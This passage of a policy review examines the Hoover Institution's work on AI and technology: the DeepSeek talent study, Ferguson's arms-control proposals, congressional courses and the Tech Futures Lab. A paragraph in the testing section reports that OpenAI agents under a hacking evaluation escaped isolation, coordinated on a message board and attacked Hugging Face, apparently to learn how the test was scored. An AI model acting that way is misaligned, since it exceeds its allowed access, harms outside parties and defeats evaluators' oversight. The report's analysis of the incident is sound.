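According to the update, the original findings hold and most "have sharpened". The main finding has not, since the home-grown share fell slightly and the share with American experience rose by five percentage points. The home-grown share is still strikingly high, at more than half, and Rice told donors in *Letter From Condoleezza Rice* that the study "debunks the myth" that US-trained scientists are behind China's rise in AI. That is a fair claim about DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is only one company.

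The affiliation data also have problems. OpenAlex takes them largely from publications, so a researcher who earned an American master's degree but published nothing there could appear to have trained only in China. The catalogue also appears to have mixed up people with the same name. It places 15 of the authors at American institutions in 2025, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, which is odd for people who had just written papers for a Chinese company.

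Mix-ups like these would add foreign ties that don't exist, so the true home-grown share could be higher than 55%. They would also inflate the citation counts that Zegart and Johnston use to argue that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than the press had suggested. The median for the 31 core researchers also differs between the two versions, at 501 citations in the 2025 paper but roughly 700 for the same year in the update.

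Zegart and Johnston want the United States to compete much harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. They base this partly on the finding that most of the DeepSeek authors who spent time in America went back to China. But the study included only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it left out Chinese researchers who trained in America and stayed to work at Google or OpenAI. It therefore cannot show how often US-trained researchers leave, which would require tracking everyone who came to train.

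The home-grown majority is better evidence, but for a different point, that China can staff a leading AI company mostly with people it trained itself. Keeping more foreign graduates in America would not change that. Recruiting such people directly or improving American schools might, but the study tests neither. It also does not measure computing power, so it cannot settle whether talent deserves more attention than export controls. The recommendations may well be right, but most of the evidence for them has to come from other sources.

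### The argument over the race

Much of this work assumes that the United States is in a race with China and ought to win it. Rice wrote in a letter to donors that "authoritarian forces" will fill the void if America and its allies do not lead. The Review's co-chairs combine the aim of winning with support for scientific cooperation with China on shared dangers.

Niall Ferguson, a historian and Hoover senior fellow, thinks the AI race itself has become the danger. His June 2026 working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five American companies, which he likens to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, and the other between the United States and China. He worries more about the race with China, which is behind and has reason to fear that the United States will use its lead to strike first. Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD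 operating system, must have added to that fear. Ferguson thinks China might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where manufacturers make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

He wants the companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants the two governments to negotiate arms control for AI, with limits on the spread of models as powerful as Mythos.

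Ferguson's own history makes the second proposal look difficult. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up, yet he expects China to negotiate because it is behind. He also doesn't explain how either side would check the other's compliance, which would be harder than counting missiles because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. An agreement about public release would still let the companies train stronger models and use them in-house, so it would slow the spread of AI more than the race to build it.

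In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in Foreign Affairs in April, Knight and Singer (2026) argued for joint work on safety. Hoover's website lists the article in a digest of outside opinion on harms caused by the Chinese Communist Party, and the listing shows no Hoover position for either author. The article is useful as a contrast with the views of Hoover's fellows.

Almost everyone in this debate wants some cooperation with China, but they disagree about whether Washington can seek dominance and get cooperation at the same time. The co-chairs think leadership and cooperation are compatible. Ferguson replies, in effect, that China has little reason to trust a government whose stated strategy is "global AI dominance." His argument is stronger than theirs on arms control, which requires each side to believe the other will hold back. Scientists can exchange findings about accidents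 with much less trust.

### Testing frontier models, and slowing them down

Zegart's main complaint in 2026 was that discussions of technology risk too often relied on "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture". She made it when announcing the Tech Futures Lab, according to the Hoover Institution. She gave no examples, so it's hard to judge whether she meant warnings about extinction, predictions of mass unemployment or something else.

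In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Zegart discussed the break-in in October on a podcast from the Freeman Spogli Institute. According to Morgan's summary in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (2026), the conversation covered why frontier models need independent testing and what the break-in shows about concentrated corporate power. Concentrated power is only part of the problem, because a small company could also lose control of its agents. The incident also complicates the case for testing, because these agents did their damage during an evaluation. An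 outside tester would need better containment than OpenAI had.

In June, Rice had raised the question of who would do the testing. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?*, she said that the most powerful tools now come from private companies and that "the government doesn't really even have the capacity to test them". That slightly overstates the problem, because the American and British safety institutes were already testing some models before release in 2024, as Zelikow and colleagues noted. But the American institute is tiny and depends on the companies' goodwill. An executive order of 2 June 2026 only asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

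Rice's remark also complicates her 2024 support for light regulation, because a government that cannot test the models will struggle to tell when they need firmer rules.

None of this work calls for slower development. Among Hoover fellows, Ferguson makes that call most clearly, warning that humanity is "in grave danger of destruction" unless the two races slow down. He draws on a 2023 paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein, which was the subject of a Hoover event and compares people in a world of superintelligent machines to horses after the arrival of the engine. Zelikow and colleagues stop short of calling for a slowdown, but suggest that governments prepare a "playbook" for the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development, so that they can decide whether to take "extraordinary measures" to secure the most advanced models.

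Hoover's fellows also disagree about the economic danger. Steven Davis, the institution's director of research, argues that any AI shock to jobs would be more geographically spread out than the shock from Chinese imports after 2001, and so less painful. Ferguson, who cites this view, finds it "quite plausible" that AI will replace him as engines replaced horses.

### The Economic and Security Commons

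Davis and Zelikow help lead a much broader project, the Economic and Security Commons, which Hoover launched in April 2026. Rice chairs its steering committee with them and the historian Stephen Kotkin. The name comes from George Shultz, who used the phrase to describe free societies working together on common problems. According to Hoover, teams of experts on nearly thirty topics are considering how the United States should adapt as the order it built after 1945 breaks down.

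The project's vision statement, the Hoover Institution's *A Time of Great Choices*, mentions AI once, as a force that makes people anxious. None of its five stated goals is about AI, though "create opportunity in the digital age" could include it. The organisers scheduled a first conference for September 2026 and a second for May 2027, when they hope to have more developed proposals.

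## Briefings, exercises and influence on policy

Hoover's scholars mostly present their work to officials in person. In the year before the Review's 2026 edition, its contributors briefed people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Stanford University's foreword to that edition. They also took part in roundtables for chief executives, journalists, state and local leaders and European officials. The Review's co-chairs do not name the officials or say what they wanted to know.

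The last two editions launched on Capitol Hill, each with one Democratic and one Republican senator. Todd Young and John Hickenlooper hosted the 2025 event, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. On 28 January 2026, Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, joined the co-chairs in the US Capitol. Rice repeated that the review does not make recommendations, but said that leadership in these technologies "needs to be with the United States of America", the Hoover Institution reported. McCormick said that keeping the lead depended on the right choices about regulation, talent, immigration and basic research funding. His list is close to the co-chairs' own, but a senator who agrees to speak at a launch may well have held those views already.

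Widom recalled that when she first discussed the project with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of the questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, and urged the audience to read the biotechnology chapter. On AI, the briefings may help officials more than the printed chapter does, because a speaker can update the material on the day of the briefing.

### Courses for congressional staff

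Stanford offers congressional staff courses that last several days. Zegart, Lin and Russell Wald, now executive director of HAI, founded the university's first congressional boot camp in 2014, according to Stanford HAI. HAI and Hoover now run separate courses, and HAI runs the best-known one, which is on AI.

The AI course drew 24 staff in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*, which took the numbers from travel disclosures to the House and Senate. The August 2026 course lasted three days and covered data, chips, safety, law and AI agents. Hoover supplied some of the speakers. The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed Zegart on a national security panel and Rice at a dinner with Fei-Fei Li and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.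 It also lists Rice as a board member of C3.ai, an AI company. Some of what staff heard about American leadership in AI therefore came from people with a financial interest in it.

Hoover's own technology courses tend to focus on biology. In February 2026 Drew Endy's team brought 20 mid-level and senior staff to Stanford for a two-day course on subjects such as DNA synthesis, biosecurity and competition with China. They came from the offices of more than a dozen members of Congress, the Senate Intelligence Committee, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and a commission on economic relations with China, according to the Hoover Institution. The team gave another 20 staff a shorter biosecurity course in Washington.

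Hoover also runs a general fellowship for congressional staff, and paid for flights, hotels and meals at the August 2025 session, according to the programme's application form (Hoover Institution, 2025). These groups are small compared with the thousands of staff who work in Congress. But committee staff draft bills and prepare hearings, so a course for 20 of them could influence policy more than a much larger public event.

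### Tech Track II

Tech Track II is for more senior people. Zegart chairs it with H.R. McMaster, a retired lieutenant general who was national security adviser in President Trump's first term. They want to narrow what the Hoover Institution calls the "cultural divide" between Washington and Silicon Valley. The conversations are unclassified and off the record.

The 2023 meeting drew senior officials from the Defense and Commerce departments, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. "We don't know what we don't know," General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then the Air Force's chief of staff, had told The Stanford Daily a year earlier, adding that he did not work with technology day to day and came to ask questions.

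Fifty leaders from government, universities, industry and defence met on 2 and 3 December 2025, in the most recent meeting that the Hoover Institution has reported. They discussed competition with China, the risks of leaving frontier AI almost entirely to private companies, and universities' trouble in getting enough talent and computing power.

After one of the first meetings, Zegart said she hoped for an ongoing initiative "with deliverables and results". The clearest deliverable since then was the sixth meeting's set of briefings for the incoming Trump administration on economic and military competitiveness. The Hoover Institution does not describe the advice in these briefings, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the administration did. The influence of the conversations is very hard to check because they are confidential, though confidentiality probably makes them more honest.

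### The Tech Futures Lab

The Hewlett Foundation's February 2026 grant pays for the Tech Futures Lab and supports Tech Track II. Zegart and Lin lead the lab. Maria Langan Riekhof, a Hoover visiting fellow who spent more than three decades in American intelligence, plays a large part in developing it. According to the Hoover Institution, she directed *Global Trends*, the intelligence agencies' long-term forecast, and led the CIA's Red Cell, a unit that challenges the agency's assumptions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote the essay on AI defence with Zelikow, chairs Hewlett's board, though nothing in the announcement suggests that he had a role in the grant.

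The lab's first publication tries to pin down what it is looking for. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They reached this definition by reviewing past surprises, most of them military, and asking four things about each:

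- who caused it, since a capability in a rival's hands may matter even if the United States had it first
- whether it surprised someone responsible for the relevant policy
- how deeply it disrupted at least one domain
- whether it warranted a major response

A technology can cause such a surprise at any point in its life, and the paper describes six ways.

| Source of the surprise | One of the paper's examples |
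|---|---|
| Revolutionary science | The discovery in 1982 of prions, which challenged the view that infection requires DNA or RNA and led to new food and blood safety rules |
| Timing | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence expected |
| New uses | Hobby drones that find artillery targets and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Rapid spread | Facebook, which went from a student network to a global source of news in about a decade |
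| Delayed side effects | Asbestos, which had many industrial uses but turned out to cause cancer |
| Combined effects | The internet, which needed personal computers and smartphones to reach most people |

Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest risk may lie more in failing to foresee how people will use a technology than in failing to predict its invention. That seems right for AI, where companies announce new models openly but cannot test every use. But if asbestos and Facebook both qualify for the list, it is hard to think of an important technology that wouldn't, so the list works better as a set of prompts than as a way to decide what deserves attention.

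#### DeepSeek as a test case

The paper's worked example is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day, which was then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to Stanford University. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

Most AI researchers were not shocked, because Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the officials' surprise on too little contact with researchers and on a failure of imagination. Export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips, so its engineers wrote software tailored to the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but did it less as computing power became cheap.

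DeepSeek clearly meets two of the four criteria, because R1 surprised policymakers and upset an assumption they had relied on. It fits the other two less well. The paper lists DeepSeek with Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September as examples of who causes surprises, just after stating that most perpetrators had malicious intent. DeepSeek is an odd example to include there because the company had published its research openly.

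The response is also hard to identify. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created the research agency now called DARPA. Langan Riekhof and Lin name nothing comparable after R1. In April 2025, a House committee accused DeepSeek of spying for China and of using Nvidia chips in breach of export rules, and announced an investigation into Nvidia (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). This was a much smaller response than founding an agency. If the committee is right about the chips, it also weakens the paper's lesson, because DeepSeek's success would owe less to clever software and more to hardware it was not supposed to have.

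Hindsight is also a problem, because DeepSeek's papers look like a warning now that the company has succeeded. Judging whether officials should have noticed would require counting the Chinese laboratories whose work looked just as promising in 2024 but led nowhere. The paper recognises the general difficulty and calls sorting through the data the "fundamental challenge".

#### Who decides what is strategic?

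Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that their definition depends partly on how policymakers react, which makes whether a surprise counts as strategic "a somewhat discretionary decision". This is a bigger problem than they suggest. If a surprise is strategic only when it gets a major response, a serious danger wouldn't count if the government ignored it, while a trivial one could count if the government panicked.

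It would also undermine one of the paper's best proposals, that reviews of a surprise should examine why leaders failed to prepare as well as why analysts failed to warn them. Under that reading, what happened to the leaders who did the least would not count as a strategic surprise, so they would not have to explain it.

The paper mostly uses the words "warrants" and "requires", which suggest a better reading, that a surprise is strategic if it *ought* to get a major response, whatever leaders actually do. Someone then has to judge what response is warranted, and the paper offers no test for this. The lab could supply one by writing down in advance which developments would call for which responses. For DeepSeek, it might have written down a Chinese model coming within a few months of the best American one, and the policies officials would review if that happened.

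Some of the paper's proposed preparations would help with this. It recommends that governments draft and rehearse response plans before a technology matures, and appoint a permanent devil's advocate to argue for taking unlikely events seriously. It also proposes that scientists play the part of a Chinese competitor and work under the same constraints, which might have helped them anticipate DeepSeek's software.

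The most concrete suggestion is that agencies work out now what would happen when old secrets become readable, because many experts expect quantum computers to break today's encryption eventually. Much of the other advice, such as building trusted teams and recognising uncertainty, would apply to almost any organisation.

#### The June retreat and the planned exercises

The lab tried some of these methods at its first retreat, on 23 and 24 June 2026. Rice opened it in conversation with John Hennessy and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA. She drew three lessons from 11 September, when she was national security adviser: nobody had imagined hijackers flying airliners into buildings, agencies had not shared what they knew, and officials had no plan for the next day.

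According to the Hoover Institution's programme, participants then sorted potential advances of the next ten years into three groups: probable, possible and long shot. In a session called "Battle of the Assumptions", they argued for and against common beliefs about technology, and in another they explored what might go wrong after the world solved a major problem. At the end they voted on topics for later research.

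The organisers of one exercise asked for plausible "what if" scenarios, not forecasts, so it would be unfair to score them as predictions. Participants considered what would happen if armed groups had unmanned weapons at scale, if Google, Meta and Tesla became more powerful than the US government, or if AI reduced polarisation in democracies. Some scenarios were unsurprising. One was about convincing deepfakes in state-backed disinformation, which the lab's own paper had called a well-recognised example a month earlier.

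A more useful challenge came from a participant who doubted that "race" was the right word for AI competition between the United States and China. The word implies a finish line, and describing a race between two countries can lead people to overlook others. Much of Hoover's work on AI assumes such a race, so this would be a good subject for the "contrarian" assessments that the lab has promised.

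The lab also planned to put technology executives through crisis exercises later in 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had, though it may have held them privately. Stanford's account of the retreat described such exercises, not quite accurately, as "long reserved for government officials". In April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for its second exercise on AI and cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Jacquelyn Schneider's maritime crisis game at Hoover in 2023 also included people from business.

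### Evidence of influence

Scholars influence a decision only when officials hear their work, use it, and then do something they would not otherwise have done. There is plenty of evidence that officials hear Hoover's work, including some from outside the institution, such as General Brown's remarks. By the sixth Tech Track II meeting, Hoover itself had counted 15 workshops and more than 750 participants at two Stanford launches of the Review. Those numbers measure effort and reach, but not what anyone did afterwards.

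There is much less evidence that officials have used this work. No known hearing, bill or agency document cites the Review or the DeepSeek talent study, although a full search of transcripts might find one that does. The House committee's report on DeepSeek came out a few days before the study, so it could not have drawn on the published version. The committee's report also focused on spying and chips, whereas Zegart and Johnston wanted U.S. policymakers to look beyond export controls to the competition for talent. Officials may use a briefing without citing it, and the Review gives them little to cite because it avoids recommendations.

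#### The biology bill

Hoover's strongest claim to have influenced legislation is in biology. In May 2026 the Democrat April McClain Delaney and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the SCALE Biology Act in the House. The bill would create a research programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop common measurements for engineered biology. According to the Hoover Institution, Endy moderated a roundtable of lawmakers and scientists that coincided with the bill's introduction. His team is also a founding member of an advisory coalition to the congressional Biotech Caucus.

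The sponsor's announcement, *Rep. McClain Delaney Announces New Bipartisan Bill to Advance U.S. Leadership* (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, 2026), mentions neither Endy nor Hoover. It does mention that her Maryland district is home to federal laboratories and other biotechnology organisations, which is reason enough for her to support such a bill. The bill cleared the House Science Committee in July (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *McClain Delaney's Bipartisan SCALE Biology Act Advances Out of House Science*, 2026). Endy was clearly close to the people behind the bill and may have helped to shape it, but showing that he did would require a draft, a request for advice or an acknowledgement from a sponsor.

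#### People and weapons

At the Accelerator, the clearest career moves have been from government to Hoover. Langan Riekhof came from the intelligence agencies and Anne Neuberger from the White House, while Emily Clise Tully, another visiting fellow, had worked at the CIA and for the Senate Intelligence Committee. They give Hoover contacts and an understanding of what officials need. Scholars can also carry ideas into government by taking jobs there, but these fellows' earlier careers are not evidence of Hoover's influence.

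Fei-Fei Li helped shape federal policy as a member of the National AI Research Resource task force in 2021 and 2022, but that was before the Review's first edition, and she belongs to HAI.

In its boldest claim of policy impact, the Hoover Institution wrote in 2023 that results from Schneider's earlier wargames had informed American decisions about weapons. So far, the only support for this claim is Hoover's own account, without confirmation from an official.

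#### Federal money for basic research

The Review argues for more federal funding of basic research in all three of its forewords, which makes this funding a good test of its influence. By the end of 2025, policy had moved in the opposite direction. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was supposed to raise spending on basic research sharply, but those increases "were subsequently scrapped", according to the 2026 foreword. In the same foreword, the Review warns that the Trump administration's proposals for 2026 would cut the budgets of the National Science Foundation, which funds most fields outside medicine, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research.

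So two editions of the Review and many briefings had not persuaded the White House. McCormick's remarks at the 2026 launch show that at least one Republican senator saw the value of such funding, but there is no evidence that the Review changed his mind or anyone's vote. Later budgets alone cannot show whether the Review worked, because universities and scientific societies lobby for the same money, and any cut might have been deeper without the Review.

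#### A report with recommendations

On 2 December 2026, Philip Zelikow published *Charting a Course through the Storm*, an agenda for frontier AI in 2027, on behalf of a Hoover team. The agenda draws on months of work, including private workshops with leading AI companies and the governments most involved, according to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*.

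Zelikow's report argues that there is no time to wait for formal federal regulation. It proposes that companies sponsor an independent non-profit institute to pool good engineering practice and share safety standards as they develop. The government would use its existing powers and money to make its reviews of new models more transparent and set up a joint centre to warn of domestic and foreign threats. Zelikow ran the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and the proposed centre addresses the same failure to share information that Rice described in June. Because the report proposes specific institutions, anyone can check its influence in a year by seeing whether they exist and asking their founders where the idea came from.
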